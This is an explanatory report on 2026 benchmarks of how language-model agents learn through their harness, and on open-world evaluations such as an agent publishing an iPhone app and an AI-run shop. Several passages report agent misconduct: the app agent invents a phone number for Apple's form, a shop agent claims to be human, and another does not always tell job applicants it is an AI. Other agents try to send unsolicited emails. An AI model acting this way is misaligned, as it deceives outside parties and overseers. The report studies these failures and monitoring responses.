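The systems in lifelong-learning benchmarks mostly learn by changing their weights. Developers of language-model agents usually avoid this because, according to *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), updating a large model after every task is costly and risks catastrophic forgetting. They freeze the weights, and the agent learns through its harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and carries out its actions. The harness stores information after each task and adds some of what it has stored to the text the model reads before the next one.

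The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, writes a step of this kind of learning as

(θ, sₙ₊₁) = U(θ, sₙ, eₙ),

where θ stands for the weights, s for what the harness has stored, e for the new experience and U for the harness's way of updating its store. The weights come out as they went in.

Suppose a hospital's agent has to find blood results in a database it has never seen. On Monday it tries six tables before finding the right one. The harness might save the full record of that search, a one-line note, or a written procedure (often called a skill). On Tuesday the agent uses what was saved to go straight to the right table. The model itself is no better at databases than it was on Monday, so if someone deletes what the harness saved, the agent has to search again.

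If the hospital keeps dated copies of the notes, an investigator with the same model can restore the agent roughly as it was on the day of a failure. Even with notes, the agent may follow an outdated one, fail to retrieve a useful one, or lose its early records when they no longer fit in the model's context (the amount of text it can read at once).

### Separating learning from prior knowledge

An agent may answer its tenth database question well because it learned from the first nine, because it saw thousands of databases in training, or because the question is easy. To check whether it learned from the earlier questions, testers can run the same agent on the same questions with its memory switched off.

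*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) bases its main measure on this comparison. It includes a sequence of tasks only if the sequence meets three conditions. First, initial attempts must fall well short of the best possible score, and general training must not be enough to close the gap. Second, the tasks must share a structure that nobody explains to the agent. Third, the early tasks must give feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, that helps with later ones. Two or three specialists in the field then check that the tasks are realistic and that an agent with a memory would do better on them.

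| Work | Length | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a database of product reviews | 40 questions | What the cryptic column names mean and how each product group stores its prices |
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 bugs | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Mapping occupied radio frequencies | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent |
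| Playing poker against scripted opponents | 120 hands | How each type of opponent bets |
| Forecasting furniture sales in three cities | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects that persist from year to year |
| Estimating survival with a fictional disease | 20 datasets | Risk factors that different studies record under different names |

The benchmark reports how much of its headroom an agent used:

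normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

In the database task, the agent can make up to 15 queries. A correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.205 with memory off and 0.551 with memory on. Its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or 44%.

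Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain across all six tasks, 25.4%, with the simplest possible memory, which keeps the whole history in the context. Agents learned most clearly in sales forecasting and frequency mapping and hardly at all in the survival task. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A large gain can reflect a poor starting point. Asawa and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.6 a notepad that it updated as it went. In the survival task, this agent had the lowest score of the 12 systems but the largest gain, because it had done even worse without memory. In poker, the notes hurt its performance, and it won about 317 big blinds (the unit of stake) with its memory off but only 115 with it on.

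The memory-off results are noisy. Asawa and colleagues ran each system only once per task with memory off, compared with five times with memory on for nearly all systems. Their error margins don't include the variation between memory-off runs. With memory off, five harnesses built around GPT-5.4 won from about 65 to 142 big blinds at poker, though the model, the cards and the opponents' strategies were the same. Differences in the harnesses' instructions may explain part of that spread. Even so, a poker gain of 20 or 30 big blinds is weak evidence of learning.

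The bug-fixing task also fits the headroom condition less well than the other tasks do. Its bugs come from the SWE-bench pool, and a fix the model has already memorised raises the score both with and without memory. This leaves less to learn, though it doesn't create a false gain.

### Games with invented rules

Testers can also prevent an agent from relying on prior knowledge by inventing the world it has to learn about. For *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. The agent plays each of the five hardest games ten times and each of the others five times. The five hardest make up half of the total score. The researchers express each result as a percentage of a reference score, which is the best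 possible score where they could prove one.

They measure improvement in two ways. Learning gain is the average score on the last few attempts minus the average on the first few (two at each end of a five-attempt series, three at each end of a ten-attempt one). Learning slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores from all the attempts. An agent that scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 has a learning gain of 65 − 25 = 40 points and a slope of 13 points per attempt. An agent that works out the rules halfway through its first attempt and scores 70 every time gets zero on both, though it may be the faster learner, so both measures need to be read alongside the average score.

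Li and colleagues ran a memory-off control with three models and compared it with five kinds of memory. The table gives the learning gain.

| What the agent carries into the next attempt | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (memory off) | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Complete records of earlier attempts | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Lessons written after each attempt (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
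| A prompt and program revised after each attempt (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Reasoning lessons from successes and failures (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| Workflows from successful attempts only (Agent Workflow Memory) | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

The top row shows that agents do not improve just by playing again, so most of the larger gains below it must come from what the agents remembered. However, Li and colleagues did not run general coding harnesses such as Claude Code with memory off, and those had the best results in the study.

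The control also shows a weakness in peak scores. Opus 5 without memory averaged 36.6, but its best attempt averaged 53.4, a gap of about 17 points due to ordinary variation between attempts. A vendor who compared an agent's best result with its typical one could report a large improvement even if the agent had learned nothing.

### Full records and summaries

Complete records did better than several methods that condense experience into lessons. With Kimi K3, they led on learning gain, slope and peak score, and tied for the highest average. With Opus 5, however, complete records and two of the summarising methods had almost the same learning gain, and the difference was well within the variation between trials. With GPT-5 Mini, EvoTest had a slightly higher learning gain than complete records.

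GemForge, a game in which the player combines gems to make more valuable ones, shows how a summary can go wrong. An agent using EvoTest and Opus 5 tried a single combination of mid-tier gems, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. The harness later wrote an instruction never to combine gems of that tier or the next, which ruled out combinations the agent had never tried. The agent's score stayed at about 83 out of a possible 791. A complete record would still have shown that the rule was based on one failure. Li and colleagues note that the case does not prove that summarising caused the overall difference.

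In Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues also conclude that keeping the plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, though their results support this less firmly than the summary suggests. The results for ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, fit the conclusion. With GPT-5.4, it gained only 8.6% and cost $62.80 for a full run, the most of any system. But Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2% with the same model, about the same as the plain history's 20.1%. The plain history had a higher score than Mem0, but both scores had wide error margins.

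Full records are also expensive, because the model must reread them before each move. With Kimi K3 they cost about $0.59 per attempt in the invented games, roughly twice as much as Reflexion. Both benchmarks use sequences of at most 120 tasks. An agent that works for a year will have to discard or condense some of its records, and neither study shows which method would then do best.

### Students and agents

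Li and colleagues had college students play the same games, with 21 to 30 students per game and no AI tools or code. They report that the best students reached higher peaks than any agent.

| Player | Peak | Average | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | +6.59 |
| OpenCode with Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
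| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini, memory off | 48.7 | 30.5 | −0.1 | +0.36 |

(OpenCode is an open-source harness that the researchers used to compare models on equal terms.)

The human lead is only 2.5 points, and the selection method favours the humans. For each game, Li and colleagues took the "best student" to be whichever of the 21 to 30 players scored highest, so the label covers more than one person. The agent's figure averages the peaks of three trials, with no such selection. The two best agents also have averages well above the best students'.

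Peak scores are a poor guide to who learns. Of the 31 agent configurations, 30 had a higher peak than the average student, including all three with their memory off. But the average student improved by 10 points over a series, and none of the memory-off agents improved noticeably. An agent can beat most people at an unfamiliar game through general skill and repeated attempts.

Lower effort may partly explain the students' lower averages. In a game about predicting the outputs of a hidden machine, one of the two best students made 40 tests in the first attempt and none in the fifth, while agents wrote programs to work out the rule. Students varied their play more than agents did. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the similarity between action sequences from consecutive attempts was 0.54 for students and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, students set a new personal best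 on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases, and agents did so in 52 of 238. These counts are small and come from repeated observations of the same players, and one of the agents had no memory, so it could not have learned what to avoid.

### How the order of tasks affects learning

All these scores also depend on the order of the tasks. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders, and the agent with the highest average in one order came last in the other. PATH-Bench, released in August 2026, controls the task order.

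Its tasks are 120 programming problems and 120 conversations in which the agent has to use software tools. Yang and colleagues first estimated how each task affects every other. They showed a model a worked example of task i before it attempted task j and calculated

M(i, j) = score on j after seeing i − score on j alone.

A positive value means i helps with j, and a negative value means i interferes with j. Three models produced these estimates, and the researchers kept a relationship if the estimates from at least two models agreed on it.

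They then built each sequence around one probe task. The agent attempts the probe with no experience, works through five helpful tasks, and attempts the probe again to set a reference score. About 100 more tasks follow, 70% of them helpful in one condition and 70% interfering in the other, and the agent repeats the probe every 6 to 12 tasks. The agent stores nothing from its attempts at the probe, so any change in its probe score should come from the other tasks or from chance.

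Yang and colleagues report three changes in the probe score. Forward transfer compares later attempts with the first. Forgetting is the average amount by which later attempts fall below the reference, and backward transfer is the average amount by which they rise above it. The table gives the programming results, in percentage points, for two agents given mostly interfering experience.

| | HippoRAG-v2 (retrieves past records) | AutoSkill (writes reusable skills) |
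|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Backward transfer | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Forgetting | 16.2 | 7.9 |
| Net change since the reference | 6.0 − 16.2 = −10.2 | 7.4 − 7.9 = −0.5 |
| Earlier gain from the helpful tasks | 7.0 + 10.2 = 17.2 | 6.7 + 0.5 = 7.2 |

HippoRAG-v2 forgot twice as much as the other agent, but it had first gained more than twice as much, and the two ended up about equally far above their starting points. The other agent would look clearly better if forgetting were the only measure.

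The forgetting figures also include some noise, because falls and rises go into separate averages and chance variation pushes both above zero. An agent that passes the probe half the time, whatever it has stored, would show 25 points of forgetting and 25 points of backward transfer when scored run by run. The net change does not have this problem. Yang and colleagues also tested the model without memory, but they report only its average score. Its forgetting figure would have shown how much of the other agents' forgetting was due to chance.

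Stored experience often lowered these average scores. In programming, four of the eight agents scored below the memory-free model in both conditions, and in tool use three did. AutoSkill was the best agent in programming, scoring 73.9% under mostly helpful experience compared with 70.2% for the memory-free model, but it scored slightly below that model in tool use. In a shorter experiment with blocks of five tasks, recent experience mattered most. Seven of the eight agents recovered when a helpful block followed an interfering one.

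Yang and colleagues also built a filter that decides, before each task, whether to keep, summarise or ignore what the agent has retrieved. The filter reduced forgetting in all 12 comparisons across three agents, but it lowered AutoSkill's average programming score by two to three points. Every agent in the study used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results may not hold for other models.

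### Rules that change during the run

Interfering tasks mislead an agent without any change in the world, whereas Continual Learning Bench introduces a change partway through, which is closer to the sudden novelty of the SAIL-ON trials. After the 20th database question, a simulated migration renames or reformats some tables and columns, and the agent has to notice this for itself. The migration also adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old column in place. A query that uses the old column still runs without an error but returns an outdated price, so the agent has to question a result that looks correct.

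Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Agents could also overreact to feedback. After a single year's feedback, one agent forecasting furniture sales decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. The next year, it decided that it had underestimated demand and predicted growth from 321 to 580.

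In poker, the opponent's style changes four times without notice, and two of the changes bring back an earlier style. An agent that remembers the earlier style should recover faster when it returns, but few agents got far enough to show this. The best agent gained about 59 big blinds over 120 hands, with a standard error of 29. Five of the 12 agents did worse with memory than without it.

To measure retention across such changes, Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts. "Stability" is the gain on the first task after each change, when the agent has only older experience to draw on, and "plasticity" is the gain on all other tasks. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, while Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most. But the stability figure is based on very few tasks. In poker, it uses only five of 120 hands, and the agent has nothing to remember at the first of those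 five. It also measures how well old experience carries over to new conditions, rather than whether the agent keeps an old ability. The main scores don't show how quickly an agent recovered from the migration, because they average results from questions before and after it.

The rules in Learn2Play Bench never change, but in ten of the games the characters, objects or layout do. This tests whether an agent has learned the rule or only memorised a winning move. Li and colleagues compared each of these games with an unchanging version. Under OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 5's learning slope was 4.9 points per attempt in the unchanging versions and 2.2 in the varied ones, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In the office game, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk predict what that boss likes, so it could act immediately when given a new boss. It scored 137, while Sonnet 5 used its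 actions to test each boss from scratch and scored 67.

### Professional work in five levels

Continual Learning Exam, also from October 2026, uses longer and more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders" of five assignments each. One ladder is about an engineer maintaining an old chip design. The agent lists the upstream bug fixes that affect the chip, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. Each assignment draws on earlier ones. An agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures.

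The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of model and harness in two runs. In the first, each agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed learned which category of requirement it had missed and could revise once. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second, where it completed 28 of the 120 ladders.

These percentages are low partly because of the locked levels. An agent that learned nothing and passed 70% of the levels it attempted at every stage would pass 70% of first levels, 49% of second levels and 17% of fifth levels, for an overall score of 39%. Opus 5's record in the second run looks rather like this. It passed 86% of first levels, then between 66% and 85% of those it reached at each later stage. A steady pass rate does not rule out learning, since later levels have longer checklists, but the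 ladders Opus 5 was still climbing may have been the easier ones, which could also have kept its pass rate steady.

The median improvement between the two runs was 5.3 percentage points, which combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt at the same assignment. An agent might have gained something from the second attempt alone, so the improvement is poor evidence that agents carry lessons from one assignment to the next. The CLE Team describes a control that would provide better evidence, which erases the harness's memory before each ladder and changes nothing else, but the main results do not include it. One system's score fell from 11.3% to 10.0% with the extra attempt, which suggests that a difference of a point or so between runs can be due to chance.

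The grader adds more uncertainty. A level has about 27 checklist items, and an AI grader must mark every one as satisfied. On a sample, the grader agreed with human judges on 96.9% of items. If its errors were independent and equally common on all items, a faultless submission would pass only

0.969²⁷ ≈ 0.43

of the time. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure is likely to be higher. But close agreement on single items does not establish that the verdicts on whole levels are reliable.

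### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The harness can matter as much as the model. The CLE Team ran six models in two harnesses. In the run with feedback, the models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. On ARC-AGI-3, a single model's results differed more between harnesses.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player in unfamiliar visual environments and measures how well it acquires the skills to get through them. Levels unlock in order, and later ones depend on what the player learned earlier. Li and colleagues object that doing well also requires good vision, so their own games use text.

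People can solve all of the environments in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark was released in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading AI models, 0.50%, according to the April 2026 revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The Foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

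The Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. The 99.9% score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The 37-point gap is a difference between harnesses on the same day, so plotting 0.5%, 30% and 99.9% as one trend exaggerates how fast the models improved. The higher figure may still be more relevant to a company that will run the model with the same OpenAI features.

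Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, but neither score was measured with memory turned off. The rise could therefore reflect better learning within a game, better prior skill at similar games, or both.

### What the five benchmarks control for

Developers who know how any of these benchmarks works can tune an agent to it. The schedule in Continual Learning Bench is public, so a developer could have the harness re-examine the database after question 20. Yang and colleagues tested their filter on 20 of the 50 sequences that had inspired it. Li and colleagues describe what a player must learn in each game, so future models' training data may include descriptions of the stolen lunches. Their templates can generate new versions of the games, which would reveal whether a model had memorised moves but not whether it already knew the rules. The CLE Team has published its tasks and suggests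 using them to train models. After such training, a high score would no longer show that the agent had learned during the test.

| Benchmark | Does a memory-off control isolate learning? | Do rules change without notice mid-run? | Does it measure forgetting? | Could designers tune to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Yes, for every system, but from a single run | Yes, in the database and poker tasks | Partly, through the stability score and returning poker opponents | Yes, the schedule of changes is public |
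| PATH-Bench | For average scores only, not for transfer or forgetting | No | Yes, on a repeated probe task | Yes, the data and code are public |
| Learn2Play Bench | Yes, for three models, but not for the best agents | No, only characters, objects and layouts change | No | Yes, once the invented rules are known |
| Continual Learning Exam | No, the main results omit the proposed control | No, each new assignment is announced | No, agents do not repeat earlier levels | Yes, and its creators suggest training on it |
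| ARC-AGI-3 | No, its two GPT-6 Astra scores compare harnesses | No, players progress through successive levels | No | Less easily, as the scored environments are semi-private |

A buyer can run the memory-off control without any of these benchmarks. If a vendor claims that its agent improves on the job, a hospital can give two copies of the agent the same month of database requests and erase one copy's notes every night. The difference in their performance at the end of the month estimates how much the notes help at that hospital.

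## Evaluating AI agents on single long tasks in real settings

The benchmarks for learning agents still consist of many tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In an open-world evaluation, people judge an agent's work on a long, real-world task.

Kapoor and colleagues describe a range of evaluations that starts with quiz questions and ends with single long tasks in real settings. Tests further along the range are closer to real use but take more human work.

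| Kind of test | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with fixed answers | MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | People rarely use models this way |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, built from real users' requests | Exchanges are short |
| Agent tasks graded by outcome | SWE-bench | The grade ignores how the agent got there |
| Agent tasks with analysis of the logs | METR's tests of how long a task agents can complete | The tasks are preset and run in a closed environment |
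| Open-world evaluations | Publishing an app | Nobody can repeat them exactly |

The same tasks can fall in different rows depending on who grades them. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for experts to grade by hand, which makes it resemble an open-world evaluation. GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model, is closer to the third row.

Five loose criteria define the last row: a live setting, a task that would take a person days or weeks, a small number of tasks, human help with unrelated obstacles, and a judgement based mainly on logs of the agent's actions and reasoning. No single criterion is decisive. Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which a Claude model played a Pokémon game, even though the environment was closed, because it meets most of the other criteria. But they count a practical deployment as an evaluation only if someone systematically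 and publicly documents the agent's role. Otherwise, any company could call a product launch an evaluation.

### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. The first was the test in which an agent published an iPhone app. Other tests had already covered writing code, so the researchers were more interested in the rest of the job, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and a review by Apple.

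The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It controlled a virtual Mac and had accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme. The researchers told it that they were evaluating it and would count unnecessary requests for help, but that it could freely hand obstacles such as CAPTCHAs over to them. They first did two dry runs to find faults in the setup, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Preparing everything took about eight hours and $50.

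In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues consider four of these unavoidable, because Apple's policies required a person or the harness had crashed. The fifth came when the agent could not find login details that the researchers had already given it. After the team prompted it, the agent found a stored key and continued.

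The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. The rest went to checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent at first did every five minutes. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent passed these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

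The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one, although it did ask them about the login details. A pass-or-fail grade would have missed this. Apple approved the app anyway, despite a sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that their own instructions may have encouraged the invention, since they had told the agent that needless requests would count against it. An investigator could use such a log to trace a false statement to the instruction that may have prompted it.

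### Answering an unpublished research question

In the app experiment, Apple's submission process specified what the agent had to produce. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a CRUX study in which the agent had much less guidance. The researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, but not the paper itself, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot have memorised the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

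The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One is about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other is about an alarm that should go off when new data make a model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly. The hospital in earlier sections needs a similar alarm.

Claude Opus 4.8, again running in OpenClaw, had six days for each question, including a one-day extension. It also had $3,000 to spend on model use, access to GPUs and the open web, and several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts.

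The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and, in one case, repaired rented servers that kept crashing. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures.

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what makes research publishable | Both agents relied mostly on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as findings |
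| Uncreative responses to criticism | When reviewers attacked the method, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats |
| Failure to start again | The alarm agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one |
| Poor sense of time and money | Both spent less than half of their model budget; the personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five |
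| Drift from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit |

After its attempts at an alarm failed, the agent argued that no alarm of that kind was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had raised a similar objection, but the agent gave it similar weight to the reviewer's many minor ones. Both agents also relied too heavily on one lenient outside reviewer's verdict.

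The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The study also has no human control like the one METR used, in which maintainers reviewed human patches along with the models'. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question with six days and $3,000 to answer it, so the grades don't show how a person would have done within those limits. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may be biased, since some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

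The harness is a less likely explanation for the failures, because GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. It managed its budget differently but no better, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. They plan further runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

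Before the study began, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but this did not happen. The group's median estimate of the chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

### Running a shop for months

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a much longer experiment, in which the company and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Anthropic later recounted that the agent had claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic reported that a second phase, with newer models and several locations, made a profit each week. But Kapoor and colleagues note that staff at the *Wall Street Journal* still manipulated the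 agent into giving away its stock.

The third phase began in April 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a Claude-based agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Citing Bloomberg, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* puts the rent at $7,500 a month and the early losses at about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, about half of which would cover rent. Luna also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend.

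In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had to be reminded of the policy it had written. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. One visit is weaker evidence of the shop's finances than its accounts would be, and the shop may be worth more to Andon Labs than its sales suggest. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing the company.

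Project Vend cannot show how much better models have become at running shops, because the model, the locations and the business itself changed between phases. Its length makes it more useful for revealing memory failures, which a test lasting a few minutes would rarely expose. Luna lost track of a policy, much as the app agent did with its login details and the research agents did with their instructions.

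### What an agent can do and how often it fails

CRUX tries to find the most that agents can achieve, because an ability that now requires favourable conditions may soon be common. Such a demonstration says little about how often an agent fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An agent that fails nine times out of ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer could publish that success, leave out the failures and mislead readers without making a false statement. Kirgis and colleagues raise this problem for AI-written papers sent to ordinary peer review, where a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances.

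Even when a researcher reports every attempt, a single success leaves the success rate very uncertain. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. To show with the same confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, researchers would need 59 successes in a row. At the price of the app experiment, 59 attempts would cost about $59,000.

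How much this uncertainty matters depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose the app agent could publish only one app in 20 attempts. A spammer who skipped the constant status checks could submit 1,000 apps for $25,000 and get about 50 published, so Apple had reason to take a single success seriously. A company that wanted an agent to publish its own apps unattended would find that success rate useless. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers report success rates for a given budget or number of attempts where they can afford to.

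A few failures are also weak evidence. Two rejections out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%. The case against the research agents therefore depends more on the logs, which show similar mistakes in every run, than on the two rejections.

### Comparisons, credit and unread logs

With so few runs, these tests cannot rank models. Opus 4.6 published an app and Opus 4.8 failed to produce a publishable paper, but the tasks were so different that this doesn't show which model is better. Repeating the same task later would not be a fair comparison either, because the setting changes. The app task might become easier if a future agent finds the published account of the experiment online, or harder if Apple tightens its review in response to the warning.

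Human help makes it unclear how much credit the agent deserves. In the research study, people extended the deadline and asked both agents to rewrite their papers more clearly before the authors graded them. The division of work is even less clear in Project Vend. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the original premise as a business run by an agent with no human input. At Andon Market, Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants serve customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). According to bzh.life, people at Andon Labs handle personnel matters, including pay when Luna cancels a shift, and the weekend staffing changed after a discussion with them.

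Legal responsibility is clearer than credit, at least where the staff are concerned. Andon Labs is their legal employer, so a dismissed worker knows whom to complain to, whoever made the decision. If Luna made it, the worker would still need its logs to find out why and what its human colleagues had told it.

Researchers may miss important events even in a complete log because nobody can read all of it. Kapoor and colleagues note that the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens. Researchers therefore rely partly on software to search the logs, and both can miss things. Publishing the logs lets outsiders look for what they missed. CRUX published them for the app experiment,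 but Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for one of their two questions because the human authors' paper was not yet public.

### Effects on people outside the test

A live setting can involve people who never agreed to take part, as well as their systems. In 2026, the CRUX agent sent Apple's reviewers a false phone number, and Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. In AI Village, an earlier project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals online, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

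The CRUX researchers checked on the app agent once a day and found the false number only when they later reviewed the logs. In their longer essay on the project, Kapoor and colleagues say they plan to monitor agents more actively in future runs, and they advise other evaluators to consider real-time monitoring, for example with a second agent that flags unusual actions. But an alert may come too late to stop an email, so evaluators also need to limit what the agent can reach. The CRUX researchers told Apple's security team about the experiment four weeks before publishing it, so that the company could prepare for automated submissions.

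### Do these evaluations test learning or novelty?

None of the three projects tests learning or novelty in a controlled way. Their agents met unexpected obstacles, such as the crashing servers, but the evaluators did not introduce a change at a known point, run a baseline agent for comparison, or repeat the task with the agent's memory switched off. When the app agent cut its costs, it may have learned from the run or applied something it already knew from training.

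Accidental obstacles have an advantage over the novelties in SAIL-ON's trials. No evaluator chose them, so developers cannot have prepared for them by studying a list of types. But they may be familiar to the agent. For example, a missing directory caused the server crashes, and a model trained on large amounts of text about software has probably seen many similar faults.

The research study provides the most evidence about adaptation, because its agents received criticism over many rounds and could have changed course. They kept working on weak approaches even though the reviews had identified the main problems. Singh and colleagues found something similar on altered computer tasks, where some models often detected a change but did not revise their strategy.

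Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they learned, but did not improve. In Learn2Play Bench, by contrast, several agents with memory improved considerably within five or ten attempts. The two tests used different games and mostly different models, so it is unclear whether the board game was harder to learn or the agents in Learn2Play Bench were better at learning.

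## What it would take to build open-world benchmarks that support accountability

People who build new agent benchmarks often justify them by saying that tests of adaptation are rare. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 earlier benchmarks and finds only two that test whether an agent adapts when conditions change. The comparison omits Continual Learning Bench and the altered computer tasks of Singh and colleagues, so it makes such tests look rarer than they are. Whether they are rare depends on which properties a benchmark must have to count as a test of adaptation.

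| Property | How common in 2026 | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced change | Fairly common in new agent benchmarks | Changes that developers cannot study beforehand |
| Novelties hidden from developers | Rare | A fresh supply once developers have seen the old ones |
| Independent evaluators | Common among academic benchmarks | A right of access to the system |
| Measured forgetting | Standard in lifelong learning | Sudden changes in the same test |
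| Realistic domains | Increasingly common | Hidden changes and repeated tests of old abilities |

AdaExploreBench is a good example of what newer tests can do. In a scenario from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing, the agent repeatedly chooses among four levels of intervention. A hidden rule determines which level is best, and at an undisclosed moment one relevant factor is replaced and another reverses its effect. The agent must also name the relevant factors before and after the change, so the benchmark measures characterisation, which SAIL-ON's metrics left out. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64% on identifying what had changed.

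The change surprises the agent, but its developers can read about the four families of rules and practise on 1,000 training examples. Public test data are the norm. Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 56 were public.

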